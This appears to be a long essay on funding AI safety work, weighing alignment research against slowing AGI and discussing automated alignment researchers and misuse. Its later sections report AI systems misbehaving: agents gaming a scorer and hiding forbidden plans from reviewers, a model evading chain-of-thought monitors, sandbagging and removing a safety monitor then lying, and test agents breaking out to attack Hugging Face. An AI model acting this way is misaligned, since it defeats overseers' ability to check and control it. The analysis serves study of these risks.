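An equal improvement in B is worth twice as much as one in A and five times as much as one in G, but the three don't cost the same. If $100 million raises A by 0.05, the same money has to raise B by at least 0.025 to do as well. Lasting prevention of AGI would need most of the world's governments, so it may well cost more than twice as much as an equal improvement in A. A rule that makes companies use a method they already have might cost so little that it achieves more per dollar than either.

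The order also depends on the starting values. If companies were almost certain to adopt any method that worked (G above about 0.91), an improvement in A would be worth more than an equal one in B. If researchers raised A above G, an improvement in adoption would be worth more than an equal one in research.

The table also treats A and B as independent, but a campaign that fails to prevent AGI may still delay it, which could raise A. By the earlier formula, a fifth year gives 25% more progress. If the chance of having a method rose in proportion, A would go from 0.2 to 0.25, so the failed campaign could still be worth as much as the alignment grant.

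The connection can also work against the campaign. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that several major safety donors have much of their wealth invested in AI. A slowdown that sharply lowered the value of AI companies could therefore shrink the research budget. If B rose to 0.15 while A fell to 0.15, the chance of success would be 0.214, almost the same as with the alignment grant. A commenter on Chen's questions wondered whether this would matter much, because money might do far less for safety after such a crash.

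Alignment work can also lower B. Some critics fear that promising research reassures politicians and encourages companies to keep going. In the example, a fall in B from 0.1 to about 0.074 would cancel the benefit of raising A by 0.05. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and supporters of alignment could answer that the same research sometimes produces the alarming results that make politicians act.

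### How many people and how much money

How much another researcher adds depends partly on neglectedness, or how little others already put into a problem. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each newcomer usually adds less than the one before. If a field's output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, the next researcher adds about 1.8 times as much to a field of 300 as to a field of 1,000.

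The figure of 300 comes from an estimate for 2022 that people repeated widely in 2023, often beside a guess of 100,000 researchers working on AI capabilities. A September 2025 update from the same source gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, up from about 100. Non-technical work has grown much faster by headcount, and the two fields are now nearly the same size.

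The count covers organisations found with the help of web searches and an AI research tool, with staff numbers estimated from each organisation's website. It misses academics and company researchers who work on safety outside safety organisations, and a reader pointed out that many Chinese groups were absent. Some entries are also too high. The count lists 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

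*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 Bloomberg column in Mint, gives larger numbers for the companies. The firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for the column, and identified 373 people in safety work among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or roughly 3%. It found 119 at Anthropic, where the 2025 count had 40. Glass.ai included security staff, temporary fellows and people who protect users' mental health, which probably explains much of the difference. Three of the companies called the estimate too low but declined to give their own, and xAI didn't respond.

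The old ratio of 300 to 1 is no longer a useful guide, but there seems to be no comparable count of capabilities researchers for 2026. At two of the three big machine-learning conferences that year, the classifier labelled 8.3% of accepted papers as safety, up from 1.5% across all three in 2023. That is about eleven other papers for each safety paper, though many of those have little to do with making frontier models more capable.

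Funding has also grown quickly. Manifund (2026) compiled grants from the public database of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest philanthropic funder. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for several other funders.

| Funder | Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's main AI fund | 2025 | $324 million | 189 grants in its database |
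| Coefficient Giving's main AI fund | 2026, part of the year | $241 million | 75 grants in its database |
| Longview | 2026 | about $350 million | First-half rise in the total on its website, doubled |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 2026 | $100 million | Plan stated in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | $20–40 million | Announced plan |

The database is incomplete. Manifund says it lacks a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, and Coefficient itself says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building the field. With the Resolution grant, the 2026 figures total nearly $900 million, but this mixes grants with plans and may count some money twice. Governments add comparatively little. In February 2026, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to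 safeguard AI development* that £27 million was available for alignment research, with the first grants going to 60 projects in eight countries.

The $1.6 billion budget that seemed ambitious at the end of 2024 may already be half funded, though mostly by philanthropists rather than the governments the proposal was aimed at. Further growth in funding depends heavily on the AI industry. TNW reported in September 2026 that Coefficient's projection of future funding assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, which Anthropic has since done.

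Capabilities research still attracts far more money. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new AI laboratories that raised $23 billion in two years. That money isn't purely for capabilities, since Safe Superintelligence, one of the best funded of these laboratories, says it wants to keep safety ahead of capabilities.

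A small share of the total doesn't show that another safety grant would do much good. Some advocates of political spending think a field of a few thousand people cannot absorb billions for research. Coefficient evidently thinks the field can absorb more now, because it has given Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, more than $70 million over two years. An earlier grant to Redwood had an unplanned benefit of the kind Ord described. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three outside investigators who then spent six days on site at OpenAI.

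### If AI systems do the research

AI companies expect to hand much of alignment research to AI systems, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) describes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, doesn't think anyone is ready to align systems smarter than people. He hopes instead for a model that is as good at alignment research as his team and that they can trust to do it. (How well automated research has worked so far belongs with the evidence on how hard alignment is.)

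If this works, trained people may stop being scarce. If progress scales with the square root of the number of researchers, going from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 copies of an equally good AI would make progress ten times faster, so the field would do forty years' work in four. Hiring 560 more people would add little by comparison.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why such a calculation may be badly wrong. In economists' models, research can usually go arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat. At any time, only so many researchers can usefully divide up the work and combine their results, and raising that limit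 is itself a research problem.

Suppose the limit in alignment is 4,000. Then 100,000 copies only double the progress of 1,000 researchers. Once the limit is reached, an extra year is again worth more than any number of extra copies. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share complete records. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

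Automation could also shorten serial work. If the 25-year pieces in Soares's example consist entirely of thinking, an AI that thinks ten times as fast would finish each in two and a half years. Experiments are harder to shorten because the steps of a training run must happen in order. Automation would also speed up capabilities research, and if that work is easier to divide among thousands of copies than alignment is, it would speed up capabilities more than alignment.

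Ordinary alignment work is less valuable for a donor to fund today if machines may soon redo it cheaply. Work on checking what the machines produce keeps its value, since people will need it before they can rely on the machines' research. An extra year would then be most valuable at a time when AI systems can already do good alignment research but nobody has yet built a system that the resulting methods cannot handle. Whether there will be such a time depends partly on how much more research gets done as more AI agents work on it, which Trammell says people have barely studied. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. That would be harder for alignment, where researchers still disagree about what counts as progress.

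## How hard is alignment, and how far has it got?

An extra researcher or year helps only if it brings the field closer to a method that works, and nobody knows how far away that is. Anthropic has acknowledged that the difficulty of making advanced AI safe "could lie anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible", as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

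### Why the ranking depends on difficulty

If alignment is easy, companies will do most of the work for commercial reasons. Few people want to buy an assistant that deletes their files and lies about it, so a company that can prevent this cheaply will do so. An alignment grant would then pay for work that would happen anyway, and the money would do more good if spent on problems that remain even when an AI does exactly what its owner wants.

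The case for putting alignment first is strongest if alignment is hard but solvable within years. Researchers might then solve it shortly before or shortly after somebody builds AGI, and extra money could determine which.

If a method for aligning AI is decades away, neither more researchers nor a pause of a year or two will produce one in time, and only decades of restraint in AI development will help. The only use of alignment research would then be to show politicians how far away a method is.

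A donor who doesn't know which case she is in can use the square-root formula, under which 1,000 researchers make about 126 units of progress in four years. Suppose she thinks a method could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 units and spreads her uncertainty evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 10–100, 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000 are equally likely. The chance that P units are enough is then log₁₀(P/10) ÷ 3.

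| Field and time | Units of progress | Chance that this is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers, 4 years | 126 | 37% |
| 1,000 researchers, 5 years | 158 | 40% |
| 2,000 researchers, 4 years | 179 | 42% |
| 1,000 researchers, 14 years | 443 | 55% |

Doubling the field changes the outcome in only about 5% of cases. The existing field would have succeeded anyway in 37%, and even the doubled field fails in the other 58%.

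Suppose she learns that a method takes between 100 and 1,000 units. Doubling the field then raises the chance of success from 10% to 25%, so the same grant is worth three times as much. If she learns instead that it takes more than 1,000, the grant achieves nothing, and neither does a ten-year delay on its own. These figures are invented, but if the real range of possibilities is anything like this wide, it would be worth finding out how hard alignment is before deciding what to fund.

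Hastings-Woodhouse considers a scenario where the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its control. She recommends that the project make assessing the difficulty of alignment a central priority, because losing control of AIs more powerful than people would be irreversible. The project would keep the option of abandoning rapid AGI development if the evidence suggested that alignment was difficult. One sign of difficulty would be researchers struggling to get rid of deception, jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules) and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the developer measures success). Finding methods that reduce these problems and keep working as models grow would suggest that alignment is relatively easy.

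### Two readings of the evidence up to 2024

Before large language models, many researchers worried about systems that would pursue a badly specified goal literally, with little grasp of what people meant by it. But chatbots could usually work out what a user wanted, and fairly cheap training on human ratings got them to do it most of the time. Optimists concluded that getting machines to understand and follow human intentions was easier than people had feared.

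Pessimists replied that a model can understand what people want without being motivated by it. They also pointed out that training on ratings works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. A rater can check the summary of an article, but may not be able to check a large program written by a model that programs better than she does. Training would then reward work that looks right to her, even if it's wrong. OpenAI's superalignment team started from this worry. The two readings were compatible, because the pessimists were describing systems that people couldn't supervise, unlike the ones the optimists were describing.

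### AI systems that repair alignment failures

By 2026, researchers could at least test whether AI would speed up the repair of known faults. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. They gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using supervision only from a weaker one, which stands in for people who have to supervise something smarter than themselves. The agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic presented the work in April in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), partly to address how alignment can keep up with capabilities. A month earlier, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described in *A3* an agent that reduces faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help.

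The most detailed results came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that public tests already measure, including deception (stating something the model knows to be false), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and tried to reduce it in a small open model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results but were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

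The score is the percentage of the gap between a model's starting result and a perfect result that a method closes. If a model starts at 0.4 on a test with a maximum of 1 and ends at 0.85, the method has closed 0.45 ÷ 0.6 = 75% of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean so that strong results on some tests couldn't make up for failing another. Scores of 80%, 80% and 0% have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also excluded any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

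Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, they also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten faults together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. By Hastings-Woodhouse's standard, this is evidence that alignment is relatively easy, at least for these faults.

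### How the agents compared with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 at the paper's rate of $4 an hour each, not counting the processors, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

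The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had to submit a method without testing or revising it, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. On deception, the agents' best method closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But by Anthropic's account, the agents' method did only 20% better than the best of those six.

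More surprisingly, human ideas didn't help the agents. The researchers started 30 runs from a human proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. So for faults that have good tests, experienced researchers may already add little by choosing where to start. They still have to decide what to test, because when the agents optimised for one test alone, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

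In the experiment closest to how a company might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. This comparison favours the agent, because the normal procedure has to deal with many more than ten faults and the agent was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the 65%.

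### What the tests leave out

The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. This limit is the main reason to be careful with the result. An agent can only improve a score that exists, and some faults have no test because they are new or very rare, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the repairs survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a company would normally do.

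Slow feedback is another problem. Five agents can make 150 attempts in two days if each attempt needs half an hour of training. If a fault shows up only when a model works on its own for three days, the same 150 attempts would take them three months. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that progress on alignment may slow relative to progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

The agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. None of the paper's reported results came from cheating. The monitor could catch the cheating partly because the agents tended to write down what they were doing, which Anthropic warns future models may not do.

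Research that people find hard to check may contain errors that nobody can see to flag. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The plan could fail because the AI sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a solution, in which case people would at least know that they had failed. They worry most that AIs doing the research honestly will produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor machines notice, and that a company will then build the next system in the false belief that it is aligned.

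Even small error rates would matter. Suppose the case for a new system's safety depends on twenty findings, each with a 3% chance of containing a serious unnoticed mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all twenty findings are sound is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

Work on measurable faults is becoming cheap, and companies can automate it themselves. Donors can probably do more good by funding work on faults that nobody can measure yet.

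### Better behaved but harder to monitor

GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September 2026, illustrates why a better score may not settle much. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. It was also better at staying within what users had authorised.

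But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and companies use other models to check it for signs of trouble. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than Sol did, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It stresses that most of the worrying results come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are more about Astra's abilities than its tendencies.

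The drop in flags is harder to interpret if the monitor has become worse at catching misbehavior. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80% of it, so Sol gets 80 flags. If Astra gets 40, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor as good as before, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40%. The second explanation is probably too pessimistic, because Astra improved on several kinds of test, but the number of flags can't rule it out. Some critics go further and say that no count of flags in everyday tasks can show that one model is better aligned than another.

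In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The rate of misbehaviour could still have halved, but misbehaviour of this kind makes that rate hard to trust.

OpenAI's leaders now treat monitoring as a bottleneck. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree not to exceed a set level of capability until they understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He gives "a successor to CoT monitors" as an example of what they would need first (CoT monitors read a model's chain of thought). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that monitorability and alignment would be the limits on progress in the near term, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*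 (2026).

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious alignment failure so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents and they broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers later discovered that the agents had set up their own message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

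Nobody had asked for the attack. It looks more like reward hacking by agents skilled enough to commit a crime in the process than like a plan to seize power, which nothing in METR's conclusion suggests. But the argument for expecting catastrophe predicts roughly this kind of grab for access and resources, even when the goal is as mundane as a test score.

Anthropic and Meta have also reported escapes like OpenAI's during internal testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Hacking tests encourage aggressive behaviour, so we can't tell from these cases how often the same models would misbehave in ordinary use.

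An optimist can point out that people noticed the attack, survived it and learned from it. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened its isolation, monitoring and alignment standards for models. Astra, which took no part in the attack, came out after those changes. This is how engineers normally make things safer, and Yudkowsky's argument that developers can't learn from failure applies only to systems able to kill everyone. A pessimist can answer that the company had believed the agents were contained, and that a more capable group of agents might have left less evidence for investigators to find.

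### Models that companies have not released

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI confirmed the delay on 18 November and said it needed more time to make the model meet its safety standards. The progress from Sol to Astra on this kind of test therefore didn't simply continue with the next model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman had already said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

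Reports from inside the companies are more alarming, though harder to check. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the newest models can be released safely, and that these models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hide their reasoning altogether or write a cover story for the monitors. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

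The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many employees "many" is. Outsiders can't test unreleased models. People who work on safety may also be more likely than their colleagues to talk to a journalist about it. But the companies didn't reject the account. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "the hardest safety work is still ahead". On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and "the quality of its alignment" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

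Withholding a model from release removes only part of the danger, because its developer may still use it internally. In August, Anthropic said its staff heavily used an unreleased model, "Model 2", for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A misaligned model used this way could affect later systems.

The delays also give a company that can't sell a model until it passes its alignment tests a strong commercial reason to pay for alignment research, as one would expect if alignment were easy. But the company only needs the model to pass in order to sell it, so it has less reason to look for faults that its tests would miss.

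### What current models can't settle

All this evidence comes from systems that people can still catch misbehaving, at least some of the time. One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many current methods would then stop working. The experiments didn't test models that capable. When Sonnet 5 worked on Opus 4.8, the stronger model scored only two points higher on an index of general capability (158 against 156), and people who understood both models could check the outcome.

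Good results on current models are also limited evidence, because people on all sides expected some of them. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that alignment is easy, hard but solvable in years, or decades away. She gives automated researchers a 90% chance of repairing measurable faults in today's models in the first case, 80% in the second and 60% in the third. After reading the August paper, she should put the three cases at about 39%, 35% and 26%. That shift towards the easy case is too small to justify redirecting much money.

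The bad results are ambiguous too. Escapes and hidden reasoning are more likely if alignment is hard, but they could also come from companies training models in a hurry with methods that reward cheating. If so, those companies might do much better with more time, even without new ideas.

Capabilities are easier to project than alignment. Pachocki projects them using a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He lists several weaknesses of the measure, but researchers have no measure even that good for alignment. They therefore can't say what score a much more capable system would need or whether the field is on course to reach it.

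Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which faults the next generation of AI will show, using only what researchers knew about earlier generations. If such forecasts held up for several successive generations, a company would have some grounds for trusting its methods one generation beyond the systems it has tested. The donor should shift her money towards gaining time if each new model kept failing in ways that nobody had predicted.

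## Could alignment succeed and the outcome still be bad?

Even if researchers find a method that reliably makes an AGI pursue what its developers intend, people who oppose putting alignment first still have two objections. They argue that a working method is not enough, because a company may not use it, the AGI may obey someone harmful, or the owners of many obedient AGIs may come into conflict. They also argue that the research itself can raise the risk by making AI easier to sell and bringing AGI closer.

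### A company that skips the method

A company in a hurry may not want to pay the alignment tax, the extra cost of making a system aligned. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, gives the example of keeping a human in the loop, which he expects to become very hard and very expensive. He adds that safety is a common good. A company that prevents extinction pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so it has too little reason to pay.

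Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping the method would earn a company $200 billion by letting it reach the market first, but would add 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If the company values its own survival at $1 trillion, it counts the added risk as an expected loss of 0.05 × $1 trillion = $50 billion, so it skips the method. If everyone else stands to lose $100 trillion, the same decision costs them an expected $5 trillion. The company could make this choice even if nobody there was malicious or doubted that the method works. If it expects its rival to skip the method anyway, it has even less reason to be careful, because its own caution would remove less of the risk.

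More technical work could change this decision. If researchers cut the method's cost until the company gained only $40 billion by skipping it, the company would use it, because it stands to lose $50 billion otherwise. The objection is therefore partly an argument for a different kind of alignment research, aimed at lowering the tax.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist moving into public policy at Harvard, thinks companies neglect even cheap precautions. In a 2026 interview with Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he described three failures. OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users so much in 2025 that it sometimes coached them towards suicide. The chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and later let users alter photographs to undress the people in them. Casper says researchers knew enough by the end of 2023 to prevent all three. For every catastrophe that surprises a careful developer, he expects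 10 or 100 caused by people who ignore best practice or want to do harm.

That ratio is a guess. Casper says other companies avoided GPT-4o's failure reasonably well, so most of the industry accepted this small tax. None of the three failures threatened to kill the company's leaders, so they are better evidence of how companies treat ordinary harms than of what a company would do if its leaders believed an AGI might kill them.

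### An obedient AGI with a harmful owner

If an AGI does whatever its owner wants, the result depends on what the owner wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers an AGI that is better than people at virtually every intellectual task. Such a system may take over if it has the wrong goals, but it may also help its owner take over if it has the owner's goals. Someone planning a dictatorship would have little use for an AGI with goals of its own, and alignment research provides one that will reliably carry out a long plan.

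They reject some philosophers' argument that alignment leads to misuse by definition. If an AGI were aligned with every being whose interests count morally, there would be nobody outside that group to exploit. Alignment also comes in degrees, so developers might achieve enough of it to prevent an AI takeover without making catastrophic misuse likely. But an AGI could also be obedient enough to carry out one disastrous order and still be at risk of rebelling.

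The risks from an aligned AGI depend heavily on whether its goals change when its owner's do. Under static alignment, its goals match his current ones but then stay fixed. This makes it harder to misuse, since he can't rely on it for a plan that he keeps revising, but it may eventually turn against him. Under dynamic alignment, it always adopts his latest goals, so it is less likely to rebel but easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who draw this distinction, leave open which kind of alignment current techniques produce.

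They then examine how some of these techniques work in practice.

| Technique | What it does | Who could turn it to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Rewards answers that people prefer | Anyone able to train the model further |
| Constitutional AI | Rewards answers that another language model prefers | Anyone able to train the model further |
| Representation engineering | Inserts concepts such as honesty into the model's internal activity | Anyone with access to the model's internals |
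| Robustness research | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | No direct route |

Companies use the two feedback techniques to make chatbots helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful and honest chatbot is also more useful to a poisoner, and harmlessness training is supposed to stop it from helping him. But jailbreaks get around that training, and a tiny amount of further training can overwrite it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Representation engineering can make a model more or less honest, and more or less inclined to seek power. Even corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, could allow a thief to give the system new goals.

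Robustness is an exception because it makes a model's behaviour more stable without determining what that behaviour should be. A perfectly robust system would resist both jailbreaks and attempts to correct a badly chosen goal.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably do raise the chance of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter "necessarily speculative". They examine only a few techniques and infer the danger from how these work, without measuring misuse.

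Even if they are right, alignment may still lower the total risk. Imagine two donors who agree that a working method would raise the chance of catastrophic misuse from 5% to 20%. They disagree about how likely a takeover is without it. (The figures are invented, and the two dangers are independent.)

| | Takeover | Misuse | Either catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried donor, no method | 40% | 5% | 43% |
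| Worried donor, with the method | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Unworried donor, no method | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Unworried donor, with the method | 1% | 20% | 21% |

The method is a large improvement for the worried donor, who would reject it only if it raised the chance of misuse above about 37%. For the unworried donor, it doubles the risk. People who argue about misuse may therefore be disagreeing about how likely takeover is. Casper, who told Shapira that he would like less alignment research, puts the chance of doom at 5–10%. Shapira, who wants more alignment research or at least doesn't want to campaign against it, puts the chance near 50%.

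Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that easing the race between developers, having outsiders assess models before release and making companies liable for harm would each reduce the risks of both AI takeover and misuse. They see this as a substantial reason to favour such social measures over narrow technical ones, though other considerations could override it. Some social measures don't reduce both risks. Publishing a model's weights, for example, helps independent safety researchers but also helps anyone who wants to remove the safeguards.

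### Many obedient AGIs at once

The danger can also build up across many owners who are each fairly trustworthy. Suppose each owner has an AGI that does exactly what they want, and a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it through malice, recklessness or war with another owner. With five owners, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. With a hundred owners, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

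Competition could make the annual figure worse. An owner who expects a rival to attack has a reason to attack first. Owners who approve each decision themselves will also fall behind those who let the AGI decide. Over time people might hand over so many decisions that they could no longer take back control, even if no AGI had rebelled.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, expects AGIs to spread in this way. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that others will build their own superintelligences, and some of their aims will conflict, unless a single organisation with an aligned superintelligence comes to dominate the world. Casper made a similar point in a March 2025 post by comparing AI with nuclear technology. He wrote that engineers have practically solved "nuclear alignment", since reactors reliably make electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities when their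 users want them to. The remaining danger comes from institutions.

The calculation with a hundred owners leaves out defence. Ninety-nine well-meaning owners could use their AGIs to detect a new virus or stop a cyberattack, so more owners might mean less risk. Their success would depend on how much harder it is to defend than to attack. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which anyone can start for free. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. Society survives fire because no single blaze can destroy everything, but a cheap weapon capable of that would be much harder to live with.

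A reader of Casper's post objected that aligned AI would also change institutions. He argued that smarter people could solve most failures to cooperate, so humanity faces a critical period of a few decades, not an endless struggle. Casper thought this assumed a small regime taking over the world, which he considers unlikely. The reader answered that his argument assumed only that much smarter systems would change how institutions make decisions, as the internet and democracy had. If the reader is right, alignment would make coordination easier later, which is a reason to work on alignment early. But the aligned systems would have to improve institutions before an owner misused one of the systems.

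If the danger comes from interactions among many AI systems and their owners, a donor needs to know which technical work is relevant to those interactions. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, rated existing fields of AI research by how much contributing to them or learning from them might reduce existential risk. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he also distinguished problems that industry would solve by itself from problems that it wouldn't. This distinction matters more to a donor than a field's importance. For instance, a company earns money by making an assistant obey its customer, but it would earn little by finding ways for a hundred rival AGIs to avoid conflict.

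### How feedback training helped to start a race

The second objection concerns the effects alignment research has before it succeeds. Its main example is training from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers from a chatbot. Researchers train a second model to predict which answer a rater would prefer, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly with that model. This makes the chatbot better at doing what raters want, and since raters want roughly what customers want, the chatbot also becomes a better product.

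According to Nielsen, Christiano began developing feedback training in the mid-2010s to align AI systems. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and OpenAI used the technique to make ChatGPT polite enough for the public. ChatGPT became one of the most quickly adopted consumer products in history and helped start an expensive race towards superintelligence. Many people in AI safety have since wondered whether the technique raised the risk it was supposed to lower.

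The square-root formula, in which progress is proportional to the years left, gives a rough estimate of when an alignment technique does more harm than good. Suppose a new technique makes all alignment work 10% more productive, but its commercial success brings AGI closer. With the technique, the field would make four years of progress in 4 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 3.64 years. If AGI was four years away, the technique does more harm than good if it brings AGI forward by more than about 4.4 months. If a rival would have invented it half a year later anyway, it can't have brought AGI forward by more than half a year, though its benefit to alignment would also have lasted only that long. Nobody has measured how many months closer feedback training brought AGI.

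Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, paraphrases him as arguing that researchers have to align current models to learn what they need to align systems that people can't supervise. The defence fails if feedback training teaches them little about such systems, and researchers still disagree about whether it does.

### Nielsen's case against alignment as the main goal

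Nielsen also thinks the basic danger is the power a superintelligence confers, whether people or machines wield it. A deep understanding of nature makes both medicines and weapons possible, and he fears there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill nearly everyone. A superintelligence might find such a recipe quickly. Aligned systems would refuse to reveal it to a murderer, but someone could build a system that wouldn't refuse, or strip the safeguards from an existing one. He cites an experiment in which biologists retrained an open model for only a few hundred dollars, after which it gave far more help with pandemic viruses.

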